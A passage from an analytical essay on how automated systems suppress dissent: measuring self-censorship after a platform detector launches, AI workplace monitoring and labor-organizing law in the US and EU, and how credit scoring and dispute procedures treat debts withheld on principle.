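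Later accounts make the result sound stronger. The 2024 article says that 87% would speak and write online at least as much as before, but in the original that figure was for spending time online. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement* calls the chilling effect negligible, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for speaking and social networks.

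Citron and Penney also describe two newer experiments with the media scholar Alexis Shore on protection against the sharing of intimate images. In one, people who had experienced online abuse became more willing to express intimate information after learning about legal or platform protections, and platform protections had the larger effect. In the other, the protections increased trust, especially among people from marginalized groups, and trust became a stronger predictor of intimate expression among women. These experiments are better evidence than the survey that protection can encourage expression. But sharing something intimate with a partner is very different from publicly opposing a rule, so the results may not apply to dissent.

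This, together with the evidence that abuse silences people, is enough to reject the assumption that every new rule reduces speech. An operator needs to count both the people a rule silences and those it helps to speak.

### A measurement plan for an operator

A platform about to introduce a slur detector, for example, should plan how to measure self-censorship before the launch, because once the detector applies to every user, there will be nobody left to compare them with.

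The main outcome should be the number of posts that criticize the rule, the detector or the platform, including any that the detector blocks or removes. If the platform counted only visible posts, it would mistake its own removals for self-censorship. Reviewers from outside the company should label a random sample of posts without knowing which ones the detector flagged. The platform should also track how often people delete their own posts or make their accounts private, and whether posts about the rule become more alike. It should not record abandoned drafts, because that would mean reading what people had decided not to publish and would give them a new reason to be afraid.

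The best comparison group is a randomly chosen set of communities that get the detector a few months later. Choosing communities works better than choosing individuals, because members of a community see each other's posts and hear about each other's penalties. If the platform can't delay the launch, it needs a comparison group that experiences everything except the threat. For example, in *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço studied a 2020 Turkish law that let the government request users' data from platforms. They compared people who had publicly criticized the law with people it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. One weakness is that critics may be unusually active when a law is announced and quieter later even without the threat. The platform should use at least two comparison groups and publish both results, since the choice of group made such a difference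 in the Zhihu study.

The platform can measure how a sanction affects the person who receives it by comparing users whose posts scored just above the detector's threshold with users whose posts scored just below it. If the threshold is 0.80, users at 0.81 and 0.79 have probably written similar posts at similarly busy times, but only those at 0.81 get a penalty. This comparison avoids the main problem with the copyright study.

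The platform should set the time window in advance so that nobody can choose the most flattering one. Eight weeks of data from before the launch would establish a trend. Results two weeks after the launch would show the first reaction, and results after twelve weeks would show whether it lasted. Days when a user is suspended should not count, because someone who can't post isn't censoring themselves.

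To distinguish lost dissent from deterred abuse, researchers need to count dissenting and abusive posts separately. In this invented example, each number is a weekly total for 10,000 users.

| Kind of post | Early group, before and after | Late group, before and after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted criticism of the rule | 200, then 150 | 200, then 190 | −40 (21%) |
| Open breach as a protest | 40, then 10 | 40, then 40 | −30 (75%) |
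| Abuse | 400, then 260 | 400, then 390 | −130 (33%) |
| Other permitted posts | 50,000, then 49,400 | 50,000, then 49,900 | −500 (1%) |

Critical posts fell by 50 in the early group and by 10 in the late group, so the estimated effect is a loss of 40. Judging by the late group, the early group would otherwise probably have written 190 critical posts, and 40 is 21% of that. Total posting fell by only 1.4%, so a platform that counted all posts together would miss the loss of criticism. Open breaches need their own row because a platform that classed them as abuse would record the end of a protest as a success.

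One week of data would not be enough. The 95% margin of error for the difference between counts this small is about 53 either way, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of 40. With ten weeks of data from before the detector's launch and ten from after, the estimated loss would be 400, with a margin of about 170. The real margin would be wider because critical posts tend to come in bursts.

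The platform should also count posts by people who had reported abuse before the launch. If they write more afterwards, the detector may be helping them. The platform should report that gain and the loss among critics as separate figures, because they affect different people.

Finally, an outside organization should run a short anonymous survey in both groups. It should ask whether people recently held back something they believed the rules allowed, and whether they feared a penalty, other users or neither. The answers would show whether the platform should first address its own penalties or the hostile reactions in Bao and Liu's model.

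## Monitoring workers without suppressing complaint and organizing

Workers may stay silent to protect their income, while a platform user may have only an account to protect. Employers can also monitor people more closely than most platforms can, because they supply the equipment and can make it a condition of the job to be monitored. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 69% of US workers reported electronic monitoring and 37% reported monitoring of their productivity.

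Workers can dissent by complaining, as the packer did about the ten-minute idle limit. They can also organize, which means acting together to change their pay or conditions, with or without a union. Monitoring can discourage both, even if nobody at the company intends it to.

### How monitoring becomes a sanction

| What the software uses | What it produces | How it can hurt a dissenter |
|---|---|---|
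| Idle minutes, speed, keystrokes | An activity or productivity score | A low score brings a warning, worse shifts or dismissal |
| Emails, chats and calls | A warning to managers, or a reading of a team's mood | Managers learn who is complaining |
| Staff turnover, surveys, calls to human resources | A prediction of who will organize, or where | Managers act before anyone has broken a rule |
| Customer ratings, location, refused jobs | A decision to close the worker's account | The worker loses the job at once |

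Employers can penalize workers for low scores even where no rule sets a minimum. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) cites a Reddit post about employers that compare each worker's speed with the average and discipline those who fall behind. Anyone who speeds up to escape a penalty raises the average for everyone else. If the packer slowed down in the heat while colleagues kept going, the packer's score would fall, but there would be no written limit to object to.

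*Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace* (Walton, 2026) describes software that checks email, chat and video meetings for harassment, and other tools that detect changes in morale. The same tools could show a manager which team is angry about the heat at work. Software can also stop complaints from spreading. *Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a white paper for two advocacy groups, cites a news report that Amazon considered a chat app for workers that would block messages containing words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise".

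Predictions can expose people who have not yet said anything. Frerick and colleagues describe a consulting firm that in 2021 collected details of hospital workers' finances, families, personalities and union activity, and scored the workers on how likely they were to support a union. Such a score can harm workers who planned to organize as well as those wrongly predicted to, so making it more accurate would not make it safer.

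Companies that assign deliveries or taxi rides through an app can "deactivate" a worker by closing their account. This has much the same effect as dismissal, but software can do it in seconds. Other penalties are harder to recognize. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, found reports of employers using scheduling software to move union supporters to other stores, and a worker who gets a new schedule may never learn that it was a penalty.

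### A map of stores that might unionize

In 2020, Business Insider reported on leaked documents about a tool that ranked stores of Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, by their risk of unionizing. According to Frerick and colleagues, this "heat map" used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, the distance to a union office, safety violations and calls to a human resources tip line.

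Counting calls to the tip line is especially troubling because the company invites workers to complain, yet each call could make their store look more likely to unionize. The map might help workers if managers responded by fixing the problem, but if they watched the store more closely instead, workers who called would be worse off than those who kept quiet.

The leak is good evidence that the company built the tool and ranked its stores, but not of what managers did with the rankings. Reiber and colleagues raise the possibility that Amazon might replace workers faster at high-risk stores, or make improvements and withdraw them once the risk had passed. They chose not to consider employers' statements, and one of them had helped organize a union in one of the three campaigns they studied. Their work shows which tactics appear in workers' accounts and leaked documents, but not how common those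 tactics are.

Because the map scored stores rather than people, workers who asked to see their own files might find no trace of it. The right to access personal data is therefore not enough to reveal this kind of monitoring, and someone must also be able to ask what the company predicts about groups.

### The dispute at the New York Times

On May 21, 2026, the NewsGuild of New York, a union, began two kinds of proceedings against the New York Times on behalf of the paper's tech workers. The union's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026) describes two grievances, or complaints under the union's contract, alleging that management used AI programs to monitor the workers' performance and failed to notify the union.

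The union also filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the main US law on organizing. The board's case page, *The New York Times Company* (2026), lists only one allegation, that the company refused to provide information. If the union won on this charge, the ruling would mean that the company should have answered its questions, not that the monitoring was illegal.

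| Question | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Did the union ask about the company's use of AI? | The union says it did so on March 26, April 22 and May 6, and the company acknowledges a request |
| Did the company refuse to answer? | The union says so; the company says it will respond in due course |
| Did AI monitoring break the contract? | The union alleges it; the company rejects the union's account |
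| Did the company use AI to find or punish organizers? | Neither the grievances, as the union describes them, nor the charge alleges this |

In reply, a spokesperson said the company had answered more than 80 earlier requests from the union, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. The board's page listed the case as open and showed no ruling. Frerick and colleagues include the dispute in a list of "algorithmic unionbusting", a label that goes well beyond what the union has alleged.

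The union objects to the rule itself and also claims that the company broke the contract. Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the tech workers' AI committee, compared the monitoring to "setting an arbitrary story quota for journalists". Even a perfectly accurate count of an engineer's activity would not answer that objection. But the union can hardly challenge a measure until it knows what the company measures, so the narrow charge about information is more important than it looks.

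A separate unit of more than 1,500 editorial, advertising and support staff was still negotiating its contract. Its chair, Jim Luttrell, told Fox News that management agreed with the unit on what protections against AI it should have but did not want to put them in the contract. In September, Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that members planned to protest over AI protections and health care costs.

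### Being watched by software and by people

Monitoring by software may provoke more objections than the same monitoring by a human supervisor. Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*. In the first, people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored them and one when a person had.

In the second and third experiments, participants joined a video call and thought up ideas for a theme park. After three minutes, either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" told each group that it was not producing enough ideas. The feed was an account the researchers had created. Participants then worked alone on a second task and could comment on the study afterwards. The third experiment made the two conditions more alike by delivering both messages in writing and keeping both observers in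 the call throughout.

In the fourth study, people imagined working in a call center where either software or a person analyzed some of their calls. Half read that the purpose was to evaluate them, and half read that it was to give them feedback to help them develop.

| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recalled monitoring | 107 | Wish to resist, from 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 |
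| 2. Theme park | 157 | Criticized the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| | | Ideas when working alone | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 3. Theme park, closer match | 117 | Criticized the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| | | Ideas when working alone | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 4. Call center, evaluation | 422 of 814 | Intention to quit, from 1 to 7 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| 4. Call center, development | 392 of 814 | Intention to quit, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

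People also felt they had less autonomy when monitored by software than by a person in all three experiments that measured it, except when the call center was described as using the monitoring for development. That description raised the autonomy score from 2.49 to 3.18 under software, but only from 2.85 to 3.03 under a person.

The gap in intention to quit under evaluation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.072). In the third experiment, only seven people criticized the software, though nobody criticized the human observer. The drop in ideas appeared twice, but it may not have been a form of resistance. Lower autonomy helped explain the criticism in the third experiment but not the poorer performance, and Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may have had trouble concentrating.

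One participant complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", which was fair because the message came after three minutes no matter how many ideas the group had produced. The human assistant's message had no better basis, yet far fewer people objected to it. Having a person deliver an automated decision may therefore reduce complaints without improving the decision.

### Criticism when a job is at stake

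The participants who criticized the monitoring risked nothing, because the study was nearly over and no observer could dock their pay. The experiments therefore show that software can make people want to object more, but not that monitored employees will object more.

Monitoring at work may make workers want to object more while making it riskier to do so. In the earlier example based on Daymude and colleagues' model, a worker whose desired dissent rose from 0.3 to 0.6 after the employer installed monitoring software would still express only the tolerated 0.2, as before. An employer who saw no increase in complaints therefore could not conclude that workers had accepted the software.

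Objections may also take forms that managers do not recognize. Sum and colleagues analyzed 200 Reddit posts about workplace monitoring and interviewed ten workers and managers. They found that workers shared frustrations, used technical tricks to fool the software, deliberately worked slowly, or quit. Workers mostly acted alone, and they risked discipline if caught. The posts came partly from forums with a political slant and cannot show how common any response is. But the findings suggest that some of what employers record as cheating or laziness began as an objection to the monitoring.

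In the fourth experiment, describing monitoring as developmental made people less likely to want to quit, but that doesn't mean it made complaining safer. If a manager can still open the coaching records when looking for a reason to dismiss someone, the description is misleading. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash when employers use supposedly developmental monitoring for evaluation. The employer would have to keep coaching records separate from evaluation records for the description to be true.

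### What workers did behind a curtain

A study published in 2012 suggests that employers can also gain from watching workers less. Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School studied a mobile phone factory in China whose open layout let managers see every production line. Researchers who worked on the lines found that workers had discovered faster methods but hid them when managers came near, because explaining a departure from the official method was more trouble than following it. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by roughly 10% to 15%.

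This complicates the earlier argument that an institution learns little from breaches it does not see. The managers outside the curtain learned nothing directly, but the workers inside could see one another, try out methods and pass on the good ones, so the company benefited before its managers knew what had changed.

The experiment concerned a group of workers in one factory, and the company still counted the phones each line produced. It supports measuring a team's results instead of recording each person's movements. It does not show that hidden rule-breaking is generally useful, and a faster method that skipped a safety step could have been dangerous. The workers also were not protesting. For a complaint to change the official method, someone would eventually have to raise it with people outside the curtain.

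### What US law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector workers the right to act together over pay and conditions, even if they have no union. Two packers who discuss the heat at work are already exercising that right. The Act excludes supervisors, farm workers, domestic workers and independent contractors, so it does not protect a courier who is genuinely self-employed.

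The right can cover breaking an employer's rule. In 1962, the Supreme Court held that a company could not dismiss seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop, although a company rule forbade them to leave without permission. The packer who stopped alone has a weaker claim, because the law protects "concerted" activity. Speaking up for colleagues, or trying to get them to act together, would make the claim stronger. The law generally does not protect deliberately working slowly while on the clock.

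Frerick and colleagues write that employers may not begin unusual surveillance that would tend to discourage complaint or organizing, or give workers the impression that they are doing so. The labor board has ruled against managers who watched workers through binoculars or, during a union campaign, started sitting with them on breaks. But an employer may usually continue open monitoring that was in place before the organizing began. A warehouse that already records every idle minute can continue, as long as it does not use the scanners to target organizers. Employers therefore have a reason to install extensive monitoring before any organizing begins.

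Retaliation is hard to prove when the software records a real violation behind every penalty. Workers have to show that they took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility to it contributed to the penalty. The employer can then argue that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 packers exceed the idle limit in a month, four of them organizers. The warehouse warns all four organizers and two of the other 36. Every warning is accurate, but organizers who exceeded the limit were 18 times as likely to be warned as other packers who did. Finding this disparity requires comparing the organizers' records with those of the other packers.

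In October 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then the labor board's general counsel and chief prosecutor, proposed a stricter approach in a memo. The board would presume that monitoring was unlawful if it interfered with the right to organize, unless the employer had a legitimate need that it could not meet less intrusively. Even then, the employer would normally have to disclose what technology it used, why, and what it did with the data. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025. The older protections remain because the memo was a proposal rather than a ruling, but workers lost an official who was trying to extend them.

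States have filled some of the gaps. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of certain electronic monitoring. A recent Maine law requires employers to disclose surveillance before it starts and lets workers refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones, though it exempts security cameras, among other things. From 2027, Colorado will let people adversely affected by certain automated employment decisions request human review. Frerick and colleagues point out that the state notice laws do not directly address employers' use of monitoring data against organizing. Two bills before Congress in 2026, the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, would go further, but neither is law.

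### Human decisions for platform workers in the EU

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with deactivation more directly. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put it into national law. It covers people who work through digital labor platforms, including the self-employed, so it applies to many couriers and drivers whom US labor law excludes.

Under the directive, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The Digital Services Act lets software suspend a user and requires human involvement only once the user complains. The difference matters because a suspended courier loses income from the first day. The directive also requires the platform to give the courier written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and to reply within two weeks if the courier requests a review.

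A human decision is of little use if the person only confirms what the software recommends. The directive therefore requires that staff who oversee these systems have the training and authority to override them, and it protects those staff from punishment for doing so. Even so, a reviewer might confirm that a courier refused ten deliveries but never ask whether the courier was protesting about unsafe roads. The review is mainly a way to appeal errors. The directive separately gives workers' representatives the right to be informed and consulted when a platform introduces or substantially changes an automated system, and they could use that consultation to challenge the rule.

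The directive also bars platforms from processing private conversations, including those between workers and their representatives, and from collecting data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms may not use personal data to infer trade union membership or to predict whether people will exercise their right to organize. They must also give workers a way to contact one another privately, without monitoring by the platform.

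These rules would not settle the Whole Foods case even if it had happened in Europe. A grocery chain is not a digital labor platform, and it might argue that a score for a whole store contains no personal data. The packer, too, would have to rely on national employment law and data-protection rules on automated decisions. Couriers in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

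### What union contracts add

Unions can negotiate protections that the law does not provide. Equitable Growth surveyed 1,634 US union members in early 2025 about whether their contracts covered electronic monitoring or automated management. About 38% reported at least one such provision. The most common, reported by 23%, required employers to notify workers before introducing new tools. Smaller shares reported limits on data collection, a right to correct data, or a right to dispute decisions based on it.

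Only about 20% of members said that their contract had none of these provisions, while 42% did not know. Equitable Growth concludes that most members do not believe they have such protection, but if everyone who gave an answer was right, the true share with a provision could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. The uncertainty is a problem for dissenters, because workers are unlikely to use a right to dispute a decision if they don't know they have it.

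Members who reported these provisions were more likely to say they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology, though the survey can't show that the provisions caused this. The right to dispute decisions was associated with a better understanding of the tools, but not with a greater sense of influence over technology. This matters to a negotiator because a right to contest a warning may help the packer correct a mistake without giving packers any say over the ten-minute limit.

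Unions that had prepared to strike or had invited members to bargaining sessions were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a contract provision on monitoring. But these provisions were not well matched to need. Retail workers, for example, often reported monitoring but seldom reported contract terms about it. Most US workers have no union contract.

### The employers' case

Walton, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, told a congressional committee in February 2026 that AI monitoring does not inherently threaten the right to organize. Walton argued that employers can respect that right if they monitor for a legitimate purpose, tell workers what it is and document the reasons. Walton said they should also train managers to recognize protected activity, forbid retaliation and add technical safeguards against targeting organizers. Walton recommended involving workers in choosing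 the tools, and warned that employers who don't will lose good employees.

Monitoring can protect workers too. Walton describes systems that detect gas leaks and extreme temperatures, and others that alert a supervisor when someone has stayed too long in a hot area. Such a system might have supported the packer's complaint by recording the heat as well as the idle minutes. Software can also find unpaid overtime. At Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system, turnover among first-year nurses fell nearly 50% from the previous year after managers began using a tool that alerted them to signs of burnout, though other changes may have contributed.

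Walton is right that the law does not treat all monitoring as suppression, and a ban on monitoring would remove its benefits. But monitoring with a legitimate purpose can still frighten workers, because a packer who sees a camera in the break room cannot tell whether the company installed it to stop theft. Walton attributes many of the safeguards to the "best" or "smartest" employers, which implies that others do less. Documented reasons can also help an employer justify a penalty that it imposed for a different reason.

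Software that scans messages and excludes any about organizing must first identify them, so it creates the list that the exclusion is meant to prevent. It is safer to search workers' messages only for a specific reason, such as a harassment complaint, and to limit whose messages and which dates the search covers.

### Checks for a monitoring system

An employer, or a union or auditor judging its system, can check four things before the monitoring starts and again at regular intervals.

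The monitoring system should not record private conversations, contact with union representatives, off-duty activity or guesses about workers' emotions. It should not predict organizing by individuals or at whole sites, and complaints should never feed into a risk score. For any other data, the employer should name the decision that requires it. To run a heat alarm, for example, an employer needs to detect that someone is in a hot area now, but doesn't need a six-month record of who stood next to whom.

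A shift lead needs safety alerts immediately but does not need a ranking of every worker's activity. Staff who handle union relations, and outside consultants hired to oppose a union, should have no access to monitoring data on individual workers. People who decide on discipline should not have access to coaching records. The system should log each search and the reason for it, so an auditor can see whether managers began looking up certain people after a petition circulated.

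A person should decide on any penalty that affects pay, shifts or employment, after hearing the worker's reason. That person should not be the manager the worker criticized, and must be free to reject the software's recommendation. An auditor can test whether reviewers really examine cases by including some with known errors, such as idle time recorded while a scanner was disconnected. The reviewer also needs to see how the company treated other workers with the same record. In the example of the 40 packers, that comparison would have exposed the problem before the warnings went out.

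Workers should be able to object to a measure, either alone or through a representative who withholds their names, without first receiving a penalty. The people who set the measure should answer in writing. If a worker objects to a rule, the employer should pause automatic penalties under that rule until someone reviews the case. Some people will object only to delay a deserved warning, but a short delay does little harm. If the conduct is dangerous, the employer can take the worker off the task on full pay in the meantime.

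Finally, an outside auditor should compare how complainants and similar colleagues are treated in the months after a complaint, including changes to their shifts and tasks. The auditor should hold the list of complainants and give the employer only totals. In a small warehouse, even totals might identify someone, and there may be too few cases to reveal a pattern. The auditor would then have to examine each case, starting with any complainant whose hours fell.

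## Scoring credit when a debt is disputed or withheld on principle

The warehouse packer can at least explain the stoppage to a manager with the power to cancel the warning. A borrower who refuses to pay a bill on principle deals with several companies. The lender that hears the reason reports the missed payment to a credit bureau, and a scoring company's formula turns the borrower's file into a score. Months later, a different lender uses that score to refuse a loan and may never learn why the payment stopped.

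### From a missed payment to a refused loan

In the United States, lenders usually send each borrower's balance and payment status once a month to the credit bureaus, the three largest of which are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders generally don't report a payment as late until it is 30 days overdue, and they update the entry as the delay grows. The best-known credit scores come from the company FICO and run from 300 to 850. According to FICO, payment history makes up about 35% of the score.

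Suppose the borrower who withheld the last instalment on a broken sofa is 22, has two credit accounts and starts with a score of 710. That is close to the national average of 714 that FICO (2026) reported in the spring. In 2019, FICO simulated how a missed payment would affect five typical borrowers, one of whom fits this description. The table shows three of them.

| Borrower | Starting score | 30 days late | 90 days late |
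|---|---|---|---|
| Two years of credit history, no missed payments | 710 | 645–665 | 530–550 |
| 19 years of credit history, no missed payments | 793 | 710–730 | 660–680 |
| Eight years of credit history, with a recent late payment and written-off debts | 607 | 570–590 | 560–580 |

After 90 days, the sofa borrower's score is around 540. The borrower applies for a car loan, but the lender in this example requires 620 and refuses. An application two months earlier would have passed. The lender has to give its main reasons, and it would probably say, correctly, that the borrower has a seriously overdue account.

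In the simulation, the same refusal to pay lowers the score of the borrower with the short, clean file by about 170 points and that of the borrower with the troubled file by about 37. FICO explains that a low score already reflects earlier missed payments, so another one adds less new information about risk. A short file also contains few on-time payments to offset a missed one. This difference makes sense for a forecast, but as a sanction it falls hardest on young people with clean records. The simulation is illustrative, and other files would give different results.

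Rent that a tenant withholds because the heating is broken can also end up on the tenant's credit report. Landlords seldom report rent themselves, but they can pass unpaid rent to a collection agency, which may report it. The figures in the table don't cover this case.

Some people refuse to pay a debt in order to change a policy. In 2015, fifteen former students of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, announced that they would not repay their federal loans because the chain had defrauded them. Seven years later, the US Department of Education cancelled $5.8 billion owed by 560,000 former Corinthian students, after state and federal investigations confirmed widespread deception. When lenders resumed reporting late student loans in early 2025, 6.1 million people's credit scores fell by an average of 69 points, according to Quartz. The scores don't show how many of these borrowers were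 protesting, because a loan's payment status is the same for a striker as for someone who lost a job or forgot the due date.

### Two digits for an answer

The borrower can dispute the entry free of charge under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out the steps.

1. The bureau notifies the lender within five business days and passes on all relevant information from the borrower.
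2. The bureau has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if the borrower sends more relevant information in the meantime.
3. The bureau must correct or delete the item if it proves inaccurate or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it.
4. Within five business days of finishing, the bureau sends the borrower the result in writing.

The bureau can stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or irrelevant.

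This is an error appeal, and the sofa borrower's entry contains no obvious error, because the instalment was due and the lender didn't receive it. The borrower could argue that no money was owed for a broken sofa, but US courts disagree about how far a bureau must consider legal arguments. A federal appeals court held in *Denan v. Trans Union* (2020) that bureaus don't have to decide whether a debt is legally valid. Another, in *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), rejected a strict line between factual and legal errors but still required an error that the bureau could readily and objectively verify. A court judgment against the shop would probably meet that test, but a photograph of the sofa probably wouldn't.

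The borrower's better argument is that the entry is incomplete. In *Saunders v. Branch Banking & Trust* (2008), an appeals court upheld a verdict against a lender that had reported a debt without mentioning that the borrower disputed it. Winning on this ground would add a note of the dispute to the entry, but the missed payment would stay.

In practice, very little of the borrower's argument may reach anyone. *Consent Order* (2025), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, after it examined Equifax's procedures, says the company handled about 765,000 disputes a month. For most disputes about debts, Equifax sent the lender a form through e-OSCAR, an exchange it owns with three other bureaus. The form contained one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, any documents from the borrower and sometimes a short description, which could be cryptic or garbled.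 The lender replied with a two-digit code meaning that the entry was accurate or that Equifax should change or delete it. The lender could not comment on the substance of the dispute.

Borrowers who filed disputes online had to pick from a menu that covered less than a quarter of Equifax's dispute codes. Staff never looked at most of the documents borrowers uploaded. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted the lender's answer without any review, so the lender effectively decided a dispute to which it was a party.

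Repeating a dispute could make things worse for a borrower. After two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed that any further ones were frivolous unless they contained new information. A borrower who objects that the rule is unfair has no new information to offer, and runs the same risk as platform users who keep appealing against a rule.

Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB made similar allegations against Experian in a lawsuit it filed in January 2025. That case was still at the evidence-gathering stage as of late January 2026, according to the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page.

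### A hundred words for the next lender

If the reinvestigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the borrower can add a short statement to the file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the borrower write a clear summary. Equifax's *What is a Consumer Statement and Should I Have One?* gives a limit of 475 characters, enough for "The sofa arrived broken, the shop would not replace it, and I withheld the last payment." Any later report that contains the entry must note the dispute and include the statement or a summary of it.

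The personal statement is the only place in the procedure where borrowers can give their reasons in their own words. But scoring models such as FICO and its competitor VantageScore ignore these statements, according to the consumer guide *Adding a Personal Statement to Your Credit Report*. The borrower's score therefore stays at 540, and if the car lender's software rejects everyone below 620, nobody will read the borrower's statement about the sofa.

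The statement can matter when a person reviews the application. FICO (2023) says that most lenders consider other information alongside the score. Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of Credit Information in a Credit Report* (2017) sets out the checks lenders should make before selling a mortgage to Fannie Mae, a government-backed company. A single disputed purchase, such as a sofa, doesn't require follow-up under this guidance. But if a person is assessing the application and the file shows several disputed accounts, or a dispute about a mortgage, the lender should get the borrower's reasons in writing and judge whether they are reasonable.

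A code that marks an account as disputed can affect an application even though the statement doesn't. *Mortgagee Letter 2013-25* (HUD, 2013), the housing department's guidance on mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, explains that the score used by the department's automated system leaves out disputed accounts, so lenders must consider them separately. An application that the software would accept goes to a human underwriter if the borrower disputes $1,000 or more of debts with a bad payment record, not counting medical bills. The precaution is understandable, because otherwise people could hide any missed payment by disputing it. It also means that someone who refuses to pay $1,500 is more likely to have a person consider the reason than someone who refuses to pay $200.

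### The law protects the dispute more than the refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants less favorably because they have, in good faith, exercised a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which includes the rules on credit reports, billing errors and debt collection. The car lender therefore may not reject the borrower for filing a dispute. FICO describes the law as prohibiting credit scoring from considering any exercise of these rights.

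But the lender may still reject the borrower for the missed payment. The right to dispute an entry doesn't include a right to withhold payment, which depends on how the borrower financed the purchase. Under federal rules, a credit cardholder who has first tried in good faith to settle with the shop can withhold what they still owe on a faulty purchase of more than $50, generally if they bought it in their home state or within 100 miles of home. The card company may not report that amount as late until the parties settle or a court rules. Someone who bought the sofa with a loan from the shop's finance partner may have a defense if the lender sues, but the card rule doesn't keep the missed payment off their file.

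A tenant who withholds rent has less protection under federal law. Many states let tenants withhold rent or pay it to a court when a home is unfit to live in, but those rights come from state law rather than the Consumer Credit Protection Act. If a collection agency reports the withheld rent, the Act protects the tenant's right to dispute the entry.

It has also become harder to challenge a lender that rejects every file containing a disputed account. Such a lender could say it was reacting to uncertainty about the debt and had nothing against people who use their rights. The rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to refer to an "effects test", which could make a neutral policy unlawful because of its results, without proof of intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) reports that the CFPB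 removed those references effective July 21, 2026. The law firm considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. In an article for lawyers, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the change as part of a rule that also weakens the ban on discouraging applicants.

### Millions of complaints, few clues about motive

Borrowers who can't resolve a dispute with a credit bureau can complain to the regulator. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 350,000 in 2019. About 5.8 million were about credit or consumer reporting, including 5.1 million about the three big bureaus. Companies closed 51% of the credit reporting complaints with an explanation and 40% with some relief other than money, such as a corrected entry.

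These figures count complaints, not people, and one person can complain about four companies in a single session. The categories also don't separate borrowers who say an entry is wrong from those who say the debt was unjust. The CFPB attributes the growth partly to credit repair firms, which charge people to get negative entries removed, and to social media influencers and AI tools. In a notice about changes to its complaint system, it says some new businesses try to raise scores by disputing accurate entries.

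Abuse on that scale harms sincere dissenters because filters can't easily distinguish their complaints from abusive ones. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) mentions bureau software that rejects batches of complaints containing the same phrases. Complaints from tenants' union members using the union's template would look just like those from customers of a credit repair firm.

The CFPB now tells people to finish the bureau's dispute procedure before complaining, and is considering a way for bureaus to send back complaints from people who haven't. A letter described by the Senate Banking Committee objects to several warning screens that people must click through before they can complain. This order is reasonable if the bureaus know who has already disputed an entry, but their records look unreliable. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), which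 covers January 2024 to June 2025, about 90% of people complaining said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian usually reported a higher rate of prior attempts than consumers did. Some consumers may have been mistaken or lying, but that would not explain why three similar companies differ so much.

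The rates of relief are also hard to interpret. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favor in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate roughly halved by October 2025. Yet the regulator says that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. It also says that companies had been defining relief differently, so a change in the rate may partly reflect a change in what was labeled as relief.

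Other recent decisions affect which refusals can lower a score. In July 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down a rule that would have removed medical debts from credit reports, so a patient who refuses to pay an inflated hospital bill can still lose points. The three bureaus voluntarily leave out medical debts that are under $500, less than a year old or already paid. In October 2025, the regulator said that federal law overrides most state rules about what credit reports contain, which would leave states less room to make exceptions.

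### Why lenders ignore the motive

Lenders argue that a credit score is meant only to predict whether people will repay, and that an unpaid loan costs the same whatever the borrower's reason. If bureaus removed entries for sympathetic reasons, scores would predict less well, and lenders would charge careful borrowers more to cover the extra losses. Borrowers can also easily invent reasons. A loan officer who weighed reasons might believe people from a familiar background more readily than others, and automated scoring was supposed to reduce that kind of favoritism.

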